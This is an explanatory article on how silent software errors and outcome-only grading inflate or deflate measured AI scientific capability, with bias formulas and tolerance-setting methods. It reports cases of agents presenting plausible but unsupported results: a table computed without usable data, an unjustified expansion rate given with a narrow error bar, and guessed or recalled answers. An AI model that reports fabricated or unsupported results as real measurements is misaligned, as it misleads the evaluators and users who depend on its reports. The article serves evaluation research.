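# How silent tool errors inflate or deflate measured AI scientific capability

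## Silent tool errors, outcome-only grading and capability thresholds

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write files, run programs and read the results. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, the prompt, a time limit and a computer. Researchers test agents on scientific work by giving them a problem and a specialist program, such as a molecular simulator, then comparing the agent's numerical answer with one an expert worked out beforehand. AI developers use tests like these to help judge how much scientific work a model can do, including work relevant to chemical and biological weapons.

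Such tests can mislead because scientific programs often accept a badly chosen input and return output that looks normal. This is one kind of silent tool error, a misuse or fault of scientific software that raises no error message and yields output of the expected form. If the resulting number happens to fall near the expert's, the agent gets credit for work it did wrongly. An agent can also lose credit for good work if it takes a defensible route that the evaluator did not foresee and gets a somewhat different number.

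### How an agent runs scientific software

Most simulation programs take their instructions from a text file. To measure how fast lithium ions move through a battery's liquid electrolyte, a user specifies in that file the atoms, the forces between them, the temperature, the length of each time step and the quantity to record, then runs the program and analyzes the output files. An AI agent does the same. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Paimon in which one agent plans the work and the others each operate a single software package. These other agents look up the documentation, write the input script, submit the job, check the output and process it further. The whole chain of choices, tool calls and analysis is called the workflow, and the recorded log of it is called the trace.

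A mistake at any step can pass unnoticed. In one test by Park and colleagues, the agent had to write simulation scripts that recorded how far lithium ions drift and cancelled the overall motion of the system. The simulator, LAMMPS, has an option that subtracts the average motion of only the selected atoms, here the lithium ions, and the agent confused this option with the requirement to cancel the whole system's motion. Only 1 percent of its scripts passed. Every failed script was valid LAMMPS syntax but contained this error.

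The program accepted them because it checks the form of an instruction but cannot check its purpose. The LAMMPS manual page *Common issues that are often regarded as bugs* lists an oversized time step and wrong force coefficients among the mistakes the software cannot detect, and warns that LAMMPS may read a garbled argument as a valid but unintended value. Other programs skip input they do not recognize. In three runs of *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, the agent put settings in a block whose name the fluid-flow solver did not recognize, and the solver ignored the block and kept running.

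A completed run is therefore weak evidence that the result is correct. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents made 243 attempts to build computer models of factories, and 30 ended in silent errors. A check that each model builds and runs caught none of these. When the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models, the same check caught 4 of them.

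Whether a mistake stays silent also depends on its size. Park and colleagues give the example of a molecular simulation for which the user has asked for a time step of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond wastes computing time but does no other harm. A step of 3 corrupts the thermodynamics without stopping the program. A step of 10 crashes the simulation, which is better than silent corruption because the agent can see the crash and try again.

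### A wrong spin state and an unsuitable force field

An oxygen molecule has sixteen electrons. In its lowest-energy state, called a triplet, two of them have parallel spins. In the simplest singlet state, every electron pairs with another of opposite spin. Quantum-chemistry programs let the user choose the spin state and apply a default if the user doesn't. In CP2K, a widely used program, the documented default for an even number of electrons has been the singlet.

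The program then guesses how the electrons are distributed, calculates the field they produce, updates the distribution and repeats until the changes become very small, when the calculation has converged. CP2K's manual page *How to make a SCF run converge* explains that recent versions stop with an error if the calculation does not converge. However, a calculation for a singlet oxygen molecule converges without trouble. The same page advises users to request the triplet unless they mean to study singlet oxygen.

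The tutorial *Restricted versus unrestricted* gives the molecule's energy under the same approximation as −150.271 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) for the singlet and −150.334 for the triplet. The two values differ by only 0.04 percent, and the singlet value does not look wrong, but the gap is about 39 kilocalories per mole, which is very large in chemical terms. An agent that used the singlet value to calculate the heat released by a combustion reaction would overstate it by that amount for every mole of oxygen consumed.

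Specialists make related mistakes. Sotoudeh (2026), in *Detecting False Self-Consistency in Density-Functional Calculations*, recomputed magnetic oxides from a large materials database and tested 339 calculations that had reported convergence. In 57 of them, or 17 percent, the energy could still fall by more than the test's threshold. In a smaller survey, cobalt oxide converged to a metallic state although an insulating state had lower energy. ORCA, another quantum-chemistry program, can check for some false solutions of this sort, but the check is off by default, according to FACCTs' *SCF Stability Analysis*. Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, gave an agent running ORCA a separate rule for calculations that formally converge, but to an unintended spin state or set of orbitals.

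The second example comes from molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms in tiny time steps using a force field, a set of formulas and fitted numbers that determine the forces between atoms. A force field works well for the materials and properties its makers fitted it to, and may work badly elsewhere. TIP3P, a common model of water, gives roughly the right density for the liquid but lets its molecules diffuse at more than twice the measured rate. If an agent uses TIP3P to predict how quickly water molecules diffuse, the answer will be badly wrong even though the simulation holds its temperature, the density looks right and the log contains no warning.

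The agent usually has no correct value to compare with, because the simulation was run to find it. Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026) point out in *MDGYM* that the agent can detect such an error only by scientific reasoning. Choosing a force field still requires expert judgment, even in systems built to automate this work. *Automating MD simulations for Proteins using Large language Models* (2025) includes a case in which the choice of force field affected the outcome, and counts that choice among the decisions that still need human oversight.

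### Outcome-only grading

Outcome-only grading scores a run only by its final answer or product, without looking at how the agent reached it. The grader compares the submitted answer with a reference value and accepts it if the difference is within a set tolerance. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) provides a typical example. One of its materials-science tasks asks for an energy splitting in a magnetic crystal. The hidden reference value is 6.1272 millielectronvolts and the tolerance is 10 percent, so the grader accepts anything from about 5.51 to 6.74 millielectronvolts.

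Evaluators like this method because it is cheap, fast and requires no personal judgment. It also allows for differences between competent scientists, who rarely get identical numbers from a simulation. Kumar and colleagues used it for 200 molecular simulation problems, with reference values from scripts that experts wrote. Five people working in the field then attempted a sample of the problems, and all 95 quantities they reported fell within tolerance. This is good evidence that skilled people can reach the reference values, but it doesn't show how many agents reach them by unsound methods. Kumar and colleagues did read the traces and fail runs in which an agent had guessed or recalled the answer.

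Judging how a run reached its answer requires a standard separate from whether the answer is correct. A run is sound if a competent specialist would accept its method and the method would also give correct results on comparable cases. The second condition excludes luck. For example, a wrong force field may give the right density for one liquid and the wrong density for the next. A run can be sound or unsound, and the grader can pass or fail it, so there are four possible combinations.

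| Workflow | Grader passes the run | Grader fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Correct pass | **False fail**: a good method whose answer falls outside the tolerance or takes a form the grader does not recognize |
| **Unsound** | **False pass**: a silent error whose answer falls inside the tolerance | Correct fail |

The false-pass rate, *a*, is the share of unsound runs that the grader accepts. The false-fail rate, *b*, is the share of sound runs that it rejects. Neither rate is the share of all passes or all failures that are mistaken, because those shares have different denominators.

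A silent error becomes a false pass only if the resulting answer is close enough to the reference, and many are. Park and colleagues had agents calculate how fast lithium ions diffuse, and checked the workflow as well as the final number. In one configuration, 17.8 percent of the runs that reached the last stage failed there but still reported a value within a factor of two of the reference. An outcome-only grader with a factor-of-two tolerance would have accepted all of these runs.

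### Silent errors in a test of CMBAgent

*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) measured how often silent errors occur in CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for astrophysics, across 18 tasks. Fourteen tasks required a calculation with CAMB, a standard program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the early universe. Three systems each attempted these 14 tasks ten times, for 420 trials: CMBAgent with access to CAMB's documentation, CMBAgent without it, and a bare language model that had one attempt per trial to write working code. The underlying model was GPT-4o-mini throughout.

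A trial that didn't produce a data file of the right shape scored zero. Rawat and Flek gave each of the others two scores between 0 and 1. The first was for the settings the agent had given CAMB, read directly from the agent's code, and the second was for how closely its output curve matched a reference curve. The final score was the product of the two.

| System | Trials with a well-formed output file | Mean final score |
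|---|---|---|
| CMBAgent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| Bare language model | 9% | about 0 |

The bare model usually failed visibly, with about 91 percent of its trials producing no valid output. The most common failure for CMBAgent without documentation was a silent wrong computation. In about 47 percent of its trials, the code ran with broadly correct settings but produced the wrong curve, while another 38 percent yielded no valid file. An evaluator who checked only whether its outputs were well-formed would have recorded a success rate of 62 percent.

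Documentation removed most but not all of these errors. In most of the trials with documentation on one task, the agent left out an option that controls units, so the curve was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. A cosmologist would notice this at a glance, but CAMB raised no error and the agent delivered the file.

The other four tasks were small research projects, which CMBAgent attempted up to five times each in a mode with planning and review. Rawat and Flek scored them against published values, and in two of the results the score poorly reflected the quality of the work. In the first, the agent fitted supernova data to estimate the universe's share of dark energy and its present rate of expansion. It scored 0.97 because the score covered only dark energy, which it recovered almost exactly. A grader who saw only that score would have passed the run. But these data cannot fix the expansion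 rate without an independent measure of distance, and the agent reported that rate as a real measurement with a narrow error bar. The prompt had asked for both quantities, so the agent's mistake was failing to warn that the data could not determine the expansion rate.

The second result, on galaxies that bend light, suggests the opposite. Four of five trials did not finish. The fifth implemented the requested model correctly and obtained physically sensible values, but scored zero because its main result was 1.05 and the published value was 1.019. That gap is only 3 percent, but it is about four times the published uncertainty. It is debatable whether this was a false fail, since the agent also did not mention the discrepancy. The result would have passed under CompMat-Bench's 10 percent tolerance.

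GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so the 47 percent figure should not be applied to them. Newer models still make silent errors, however. When Park and colleagues gave a single GPT-5 agent the full lithium-ion task 30 times, 17 runs passed, 12 contained silent errors and one failed visibly. Kumar and colleagues, who tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, found that the stronger ones complete more simulations but get the physics wrong. As models get better at keeping the software running, a larger share of their remaining failures may well be silent.

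### Faults in the evaluator's tools and answers

The evaluator can also cause a wrong verdict. The reference value may be wrong, the question may omit information needed to answer it, or the grading program may misread a correct submission. Such errors are common and provide no information about the agent. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks. Benchmark errors accounted for 63 percent of the error cases they audited, and the published scores substantially understated what the models could do.

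Simulation benchmarks carry the same risk, because their reference values often come from the kind of software the agents use. If an evaluator's calculation had converged to one of the false states Sotoudeh describes, the benchmark would fail an agent that found the true lower state and pass one that repeated the evaluator's mistake.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the software itself is faulty. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* recounts how a coding agent rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, and introduced errors that were hard to spot from the output. One bug surfaced only when researchers ran the code on thousands of synthetic datasets with known answers. A second agent that called such a package correctly would still return a wrong number. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) deliberately gives agents a simulator that is too coarse or physically wrong, to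 see whether they notice the problem and correct for it. At default settings, the nine models it tested fell short mainly in noticing and correcting for these problems. Failing to notice a fault should count against an agent only if the test gives it a way to find the fault; otherwise, the evaluator is responsible.

### How a score bears on a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or stricter limits on what the model will help with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks that use such thresholds. For chemical and biological risks, the central concern is uplift, which is how much AI help increases a person's success at a task. Developers cannot directly measure uplift toward a real weapon, so they test models on safer tasks that require some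 of the same skills and compare the scores with a level fixed in advance or with experts' performance. A low score supports the judgment that the model is below the threshold, while a high score may lead to further tests or to the stronger safeguards. False passes make a model look closer to the threshold than it is, and false fails make it look further away. Their net effect on the score depends on the two error rates and on how many of the runs were sound.

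## Calculating how grading errors move a score

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and 10 of them are sound. The grader passes 10 percent of unsound runs (*a* = 0.10) and rejects 20 percent of sound runs (*b* = 0.20). It therefore passes 8 of the 10 sound runs and 9 of the 90 unsound ones. The agent scores 17 percent although only 10 percent of its runs were sound, and more than half of its passes are false.

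A stronger agent with 60 sound runs out of 100 gets 48 passes from those runs and 4 from the other 40. It scores 52 percent, 8 points too low, even though the same grader inflates the weaker agent's score.

### The formula and the break-even point

Let *s* be the true share of runs that are sound and *m* the measured score, which is the share of runs that the grader passes. Sound runs make up *s* of the total, and the grader accepts 1 − *b* of them. Unsound runs make up the remaining 1 − *s*, and the grader accepts *a* of them. Adding the two kinds of pass gives the score:

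*m* = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Subtracting *s* from both sides gives the bias:

*m* − *s* = *a*(1 − *s*) − *bs*

False passes add *a*(1 − *s*) to the score and false fails remove *bs*. The two cancel at the break-even point:

*s* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Grading errors inflate the scores of models below this point and deflate the scores of models above it. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20, the break-even point is one third.

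| True share of sound runs, *s* | Measured score, *m* | Bias | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | +0.07 | 53% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 0.485 | −0.065 | 9% |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0% |

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s, because medical tests also make errors in both directions. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the rapid test had missed about 6 percent of infected people and given a positive result to about 3 percent of uninfected people. With those error rates, the estimated prevalence is only 2.4 percent, so more than half of the positive results were probably false.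 This estimate is rough, since the 3 percent comes from one person in 32. Low scores need similar care, because when sound runs are rare, even a small false-pass rate can produce most of the passes.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Error rates of 0.01 and 0.02 also break even at one third, though every bias is a tenth as large. A grader that accepts bad work more readily than it rejects good work has a much higher break-even point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.10, which inflates the score of any model whose true score is below 0.75.

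Two graders can therefore give quite different scores to the same work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic grading, reports error rates for two graders on a set of mathematics problems. A grader that used fixed rules rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. By the formula, a model that answers half the problems correctly would score 45 percent with the first grader and 59 percent with the second. These error rates concern only the final answer and would differ if the evaluator also cared about the method.

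### Cut-offs and differences between models

Deflation matters most when a model is close to a cut-off. With the original error rates, a model whose true share of sound runs is 0.55 scores 0.485 and appears to miss a cut-off of 0.50. A model needs a true share of about 0.57 to score 0.50, so any model with a true share between 0.50 and 0.57 appears to fall short. If the error rates were swapped (*a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.10), a model with a true share of 0.45 would score 0.515 and appear to pass.

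Grading errors also shrink the differences between models. Rearranging the formula gives

*m* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*

The factor 1 − *a* − *b* is the slope, the amount by which the score rises for each unit of real improvement. In the example the slope is 0.70, so the two agents at the start of this section differ by 50 points in sound work but by only 35 points in score. Scores also range only from 0.10, for a model that never works soundly, to 0.80, for one that always does. An evaluator who saw several models level off near 0.80 might conclude that the last fifth of the tasks was very hard, when the models had solved every task. Grading errors shrink the measured difference between people working with and without AI help in the same way.

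Grading errors shrink the differences between scores but not the random variation between runs, so with a slope of 0.70, an evaluator needs roughly twice as many runs to detect a given real improvement (1/0.70² is about 2). If *a* + *b* = 1, the grader passes sound and unsound runs equally often, so the slope is zero and the score carries no information. If the slope is above zero, an evaluator can estimate *a* and *b* from an audited sample, then solve the formula to estimate *s*.

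### Repeated attempts and chained steps

Some evaluators give an agent several attempts at each task and count the task as passed if any attempt passes. This makes sense in risk assessment because a malicious user can also try again. But each attempt is another chance for an unsound answer to land within the tolerance. With *a* = 0.10 and independent attempts, an agent that can never do a task soundly has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one false pass in five attempts. False fails almost disappear, because the grader would have to reject five sound runs in a row.

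Allowing several attempts per task can turn a deflated score into an inflated one. Suppose an agent always does 60 percent of the tasks correctly and can do none of the rest. With one attempt per task, it scores 0.52. With five, it scores about 0.76, because the grader passes nearly all of the first group and wrongly passes 41 percent of the second.

Real models tend to get stuck on particular tasks. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 mathematics problems, which it solved 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would have solved 96 percent of them at least once in ten attempts. It solved only 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems. When a model does pass problems like these, the passes are more likely to be false than passes on other problems. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan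 (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the share of passing solutions to programming tasks that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, since models passed the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck mathematics answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts found that 28 percent of these answers were wrong when the first pass came within two attempts, and 49 percent when it took five to eight.

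The 41 percent figure is an upper estimate, because attempts at the same task are rarely independent. An agent that picks the same unsuitable force field each time will get nearly the same number, so its attempts will usually all pass or all fail. If every attempt gives the same result, five attempts are no more likely than one to produce a false pass.

One possible remedy is to count an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, as the CoT-Pass@K measure does in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Its accuracy depends on how well the reasoning is checked. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the measure by planting errors in the steps of solutions, and the language models that judged the reasoning did not reliably detect them.

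Errors accumulate in the opposite direction when a task is a chain of steps that must all pass. If the grader wrongly rejects 20 percent of sound steps, independently of one another, a run with five sound steps passes with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the false-fail rate for the whole task is 67 percent. False passes become rare, with a run of one unsound step and four sound ones passing only about 4 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator requires an agent to succeed on every one of several attempts.

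*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday tasks, shows how far strict requirements can lower a score. One task asked agents to choose a restaurant from conflicting records and to name the files that supported the choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs passed all nine checks, and 518 failed solely because the agent did not name the required files. Those 518 were correct fails for the task as written, but would be false fails if someone read the 26 percent pass rate as how often agents find the right restaurant. Publishing the pass rate for each check would prevent that misreading.

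### Why the error rates vary

Both *a* and *b* change with the task, although the examples so far hold them fixed. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers rejected 7 to 14 percent of correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65 percent in general science. Another checker in their review rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent on the hardest quarter. Strong models gain most of their lead on hard problems, so a grader like this understates it.

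The false-pass rate also depends on how a model fails. A run that crashes and submits nothing cannot pass, so *a* is the share of unsound runs that fail silently, multiplied by the chance that a silent error still produces an answer within the tolerance. If that chance is 20 percent, a model whose unsound runs fail silently a quarter of the time has a false-pass rate of 0.05, and one whose unsound runs fail silently 90 percent of the time has a rate of 0.18. When both models work soundly 30 percent of the time and *b* = 0.20, the first scores 0.275 and the second 0.366, a gap of about 9 points even though they did the same amount of sound work.

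The harness can cause such a shift on its own. In the test by Rawat and Flek, about a tenth of the language model's failures were silent when it worked alone, and more than half when it worked inside CMBAgent without documentation. Retrying also removes crashes more readily than silent errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error from a tool as a problem in 91 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. The 59 percent figure may overstate how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 27 percent of trials in which the tool worked.

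Another reason stronger models may have higher false-pass rates is that their mistakes are subtler. Iyengar used a thorough set of tests to identify wrong programs, then measured what share of them had passed a benchmark's original, weaker tests. The share rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives. This can be true alongside the finding above, even though the two seem opposed, because they measure the share of passes that are wrong, not *a*. Assuming no false fails, if a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and has a false-pass rate of 1.5 percent, about 12 percent of its passes are false. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and has a false-pass rate of 31 percent, only about 3 percent of its passes are false, because it has so few wrong answers.

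In other cases, the weaker models make the silent error. In a genetics task from *DISCERN* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol analyzed the data correctly, while GLM-5.2 and GPT-4.1 returned a plausible table of results calculated without any usable data. An evaluator should therefore measure *a* separately for each model and harness.

Correcting different models' scores with the same pair of error rates can rank the models in the wrong order. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The slope was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3, so the grader could barely distinguish Gemma 3's correct answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both scores with one shared pair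 of error rates put Gemma 3 even further behind, by 33 points.

### What the formula assumes

The formula is exact for any finished set of runs if *a* and *b* are the error rates in that set. It can be wrong when an evaluator measures *a* and *b* on one set and applies them to another. Lee and colleagues assume that the grader's chance of error depends only on whether the work is truly correct, and that this chance is the same in both sets. A new model, a new harness or a different mix of tasks can break this assumption.

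The false-pass rate can differ between models even when the tasks and the grader stay the same. In a hypothetical benchmark, half the tasks have a tight tolerance and a false-pass rate of 0.05, and the other half have a loose tolerance and a rate of 0.30. A weak model that gets every task wrong has an average false-pass rate of 0.175, while a stronger model that gets only the loosely graded tasks wrong has a rate of 0.30.

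The formula also treats every run as either sound or unsound, but which one it is depends on what the evaluator wants to know. As Gupta and Joshi point out, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the grader is supposed to reward valid reasoning. Similarly, CMBAgent's supernova analysis was sound for dark energy but not for the expansion rate.

Specialists may disagree about which method is correct. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), an agent tested whether one supplier's drone blades passed inspection more often than another's by a stated margin. It reported a p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be by chance, of 0.006, half the reference value of 0.012. *Grading the Grader* classes this as a real analytical error that automated grading could not diagnose. A factor of exactly two usually means that one calculation tested for a difference in one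 direction and the other in both. Some statisticians would defend the one-directional test for a question worded this way.

Partial credit is one way to grade work of intermediate quality. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, weights each criterion and caps the score if the work lacks an essential property. Four of the models it tested earned full credit in only 1.0 to 3.8 percent of runs, so pass-or-fail grading would have made them look almost identical. *KWBench* (2026), which tests professional work, gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails, on the grounds that a financial model with the wrong discount rate is worse than useless, however well written. The stricter rule seems right for errors that invalidate the result, such as a wrong spin state, and partial credit for errors that only make it less precise. But with three levels of quality instead of two, the evaluator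 has to estimate six error rates.

A simpler option is to keep two levels and report disputed runs separately. Suppose specialists call 40 of 100 runs sound, 50 unsound and 10 disputed. The grader passes 32 of the sound runs, 5 of the unsound runs and 8 of the disputed runs, so the score is 0.45. The true share is 0.50 if the disputed runs count as sound and 0.40 if they count as unsound, so the score is either 5 points too low or 5 points too high.

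## Setting the tolerance around a reference value

A wider tolerance lowers one error rate, *b*, by accepting more sound runs, but raises the other, *a*, by accepting more unsound runs. Evaluators therefore need a basis for the width they choose, and at least five are available.

### Five ways to choose a tolerance

Some fields have a conventional tolerance. Chemists often aim for errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole, because an error of that size in an energy barrier changes the predicted reaction rate at room temperature about fivefold. The benchmark Crucible uses limits of 1 and 2 kilocalories per mole. A limit like this is based on how the answer will be used, and an evaluator can't easily adjust it to suit a particular model. But it doesn't account for how much a correct calculation varies from run to run, so it works better for quantities that software computes almost exactly than for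 averages from a noisy simulation.

A percentage tolerance, such as CompMat-Bench's 10 percent, is simple and works in any unit. It makes sense only if zero is a meaningful point on the scale and the reference value is not close to zero. It works poorly for the total energy of an oxygen molecule. Five percent of that energy is about 7.5 hartree, more than a hundred times the gap between the right and wrong spin states, so a 5 percent tolerance would accept both. The same mistake is easy to catch in a reaction energy. Burning a mole of methane releases about 190 kilocalories and consumes two moles of oxygen, so the wrong spin state would overstate the heat by about 78 kilocalories, or 40 percent.

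A statistical interval accepts any answer whose difference from the reference value could be due to chance. Repeated simulations of moving atoms give slightly different averages, and the evaluator can estimate this scatter separately for each quantity. The tolerance is then tight for a density that settles quickly and loose for a diffusion rate that needs a long run. However, the interval covers only random differences, so it narrows as the runs get longer and eventually excludes answers from competent people who chose a slightly different method.

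To allow for such choices, the evaluator can compute the answer by several valid methods and set the tolerance to cover all the results. This is the most direct protection against false fails, but it takes a lot of expert time and covers only the methods that someone thought to try.

When the task is to reproduce a published result, the evaluator can ask the original authors for a tolerance, as ReplicationBench does in testing whether agents can reproduce findings from astrophysics papers. Authors know the quirks of their data and how large a deviation would change their conclusion. But they may also see their own choices as the only correct ones, so a second specialist should review the tolerance.

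### MDGYM's acceptance rule

Kumar and colleagues combine a percentage with a statistical interval. Their grader accepts a reported value *x* if

|*x* − *x*_ref| ≤ max(0.05|*x*_ref|, 2.77σ)

The left side is the distance between the agent's value and the reference value, *x*_ref. The right side is the larger of 5 percent of the reference value and an allowance based on σ, the standard error of the reference value. The standard error measures how far the result of a finite run typically falls from the result of an endless run.

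Successive readings from a simulation resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent measurements. Kumar and colleagues therefore estimate σ for time averages by blocking, which groups the readings into longer and longer blocks until the block averages behave as if independent. For quantities obtained by fitting a line, such as a material's stiffness, they use the uncertainty of the fit.

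The factor 2.77 allows for random error in both the agent's answer and the reference value. If two independent estimates each have a standard error of σ, their difference has a standard error of √2 × σ. About 95 percent of such differences fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, of zero. This assumes that the agent's run is as precise as the reference run. An agent that simulated for only a quarter as long would have twice the standard error, and its answer would fall within 2.77σ of the reference value only about 78 percent of the time, even with a correct method.

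The 5 percent floor allows for rounding and for setup choices that the problem statement leaves open. It exceeds the statistical allowance when σ is below 1.8 percent of the reference. With a reference of 100 and a σ of 1, the statistical allowance is 2.77 and the floor is 5, so the tolerance is 5. With a σ of 3, the statistical allowance is 8.3, which is above the floor, so the tolerance is 8.3.

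Kumar and colleagues apply this rule to every quantity, which makes it transparent, but it works poorly for some of them. Their easy problems ask for properties such as temperature, pressure and total energy per particle. In a simulation with a thermostat, the temperature stays near the requested value even if the force field is wrong. A 5% tolerance at 300 kelvin allows a deviation of 15 kelvin, so a temperature check would almost never detect the error.

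Asking for several quantities helps catch errors, because an error that barely changes one quantity may greatly change another. Kumar and colleagues count a problem as solved only if every requested quantity passes, but their 200 problems ask for only 366 quantities, fewer than two each on average. Extra quantities also make sound runs more likely to fail. Where the statistical allowance applies, a sound answer has a 5 percent chance of failing on each quantity, so about 14 percent of sound runs would fail a problem with three independent quantities.

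### What the human check establishes

The 95 human answers, all of which fell within this tolerance, came from four doctoral students and one master's student. Each student simulated ten systems, five in LAMMPS and five in GROMACS, another widely used simulator. They started from the same structure files as the agents.

With no failures in 95 attempts, the false-fail rate for people like these is probably below about 3 percent per quantity. If quantities from the same system tend to pass or fail together, the limit is weaker, at about 6 percent per system, because there were only 50 systems. The statistical allowance alone would have rejected around five of the 95 answers by chance, so the 5 percent floor probably set the tolerance in many cases.

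An evaluator learns less from the check about defensible alternatives, because the problem statements fix most choices in advance. One example, on polyethylene, specifies the force field, system size, cutoff distances, time step and number of steps. Kumar and colleagues state that the benchmark does not test the choice of physical model. A looser problem statement would produce more variation among competent people's answers, and a 5 percent tolerance might then be too narrow.

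To estimate the false-pass rate as well, someone would have had to submit simulations with deliberate mistakes and count how many the rule accepted.

### Why width alone is not enough

Suppose the reference is 100, the tolerance is 5, and results scatter from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. An agent uses a wrong setting that raises the result by 3 percent, so its answers center on 103. The upper limit of 105 is two standard deviations above that average, so about 98 percent of the answers pass.

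Another agent follows a defensible convention that the evaluator did not use, such as another accepted way of fitting a line to the data. This raises its result by 7 percent, so its answers center on 107. An answer passes only if it is 105 or below, so about 98 percent fail.

The evaluator could try a different width:

| Tolerance | Passes with the reference method (centered on 100) | Passes with the wrong setting (centered on 103) | Passes with the defensible convention (centered on 107) |
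|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 16% | about 0% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 50% | about 0% |
| 5 | about 100% | 98% | 2% |
| 7 | about 100% | about 100% | 50% |
| 9 | about 100% | about 100% | 98% |

No tolerance width accepts answers from the defensible convention and rejects those from the wrong setting, because the wrong setting gives answers closer to the reference. If all sound runs followed the convention and all unsound runs used the wrong setting, *a* and *b* would both be 0.98 at a tolerance of 5. The slope, 1 − *a* − *b*, would then be −0.96, so the score would fall as the agent improved.

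The evaluator has to change something other than the width of the tolerance. The simplest change is to name the convention in the task, so that sound runs center on 100. A tolerance of 2 would then accept 95 percent of sound runs and 16 percent of runs with the wrong setting. If the task should leave the convention open, the grader can accept answers in two narrow ranges, 98 to 102 and 105 to 109. These ranges accept 95 percent of runs by either sound method and 18 percent of runs with the wrong setting.

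Running the simulations four times as long halves the scatter, which lets the evaluator narrow each range to 1.5 on either side of its center. The grader would then accept more than 99 percent of sound runs and about 0.1 percent of runs with the wrong setting. This works only if the evaluator knows about the convention beforehand, so evaluators need to find out how conventions differ among competent people.

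### Computing the answer by several valid methods

Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *SpatialBench*, a benchmark of 146 problems in spatial biology, which measures the activity of genes at known positions in a tissue. They computed reference answers by several valid approaches, measured the range of results, and set tolerances to accept all the valid approaches and reject incorrect ones. They also tested edge cases, such as answers that are off by one.

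In one task, the agent removes cells with very few detected molecules and reports how many cells remain. The reference is 1,374,915 and the tolerance is 50 cells, or less than 0.004 percent of the reference. Workman and colleagues explain that an answer can still pass if the agent uses a slightly different cutoff, such as removing cells with 10 or fewer molecules instead of fewer than 10. An analysis that removes 40 percent of the cells fails.

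Whether a tolerance of 50 is enough depends on which cutoffs count as valid. According to the published description, the agent must remove cells with "very low" counts, but no number is given. For a related filter, on the number of genes detected per cell, Workman and colleagues consider any minimum from 5 to 20 reasonable in some assays. If two competent analysts chose different reasonable cutoffs, one of them would fail with a tolerance of 50 unless very few of the 1.4 million cells lay between those cutoffs. Some of the benchmark's other filtering tasks have much wider tolerances, up to 6,265.

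The models scored lowest on quality control, the category that includes these filters, with pass rates of about 10 to 22 percent in the basic harness. Some of those failures could be false fails, but real mistakes probably explain more of them, since most of the models typically required 200 genes per cell, a cutoff suited to a different kind of experiment.

Another task has a problem that no tolerance could fix. The agent rescales the gene counts in each cell, takes logarithms, and standardizes each gene by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then reports the mean of one standardized gene, with a tolerance of 0.05. The mean of a standardized gene is always zero, so an agent would pass even if it skipped the rescaling and the logarithms, or answered zero without opening the data.

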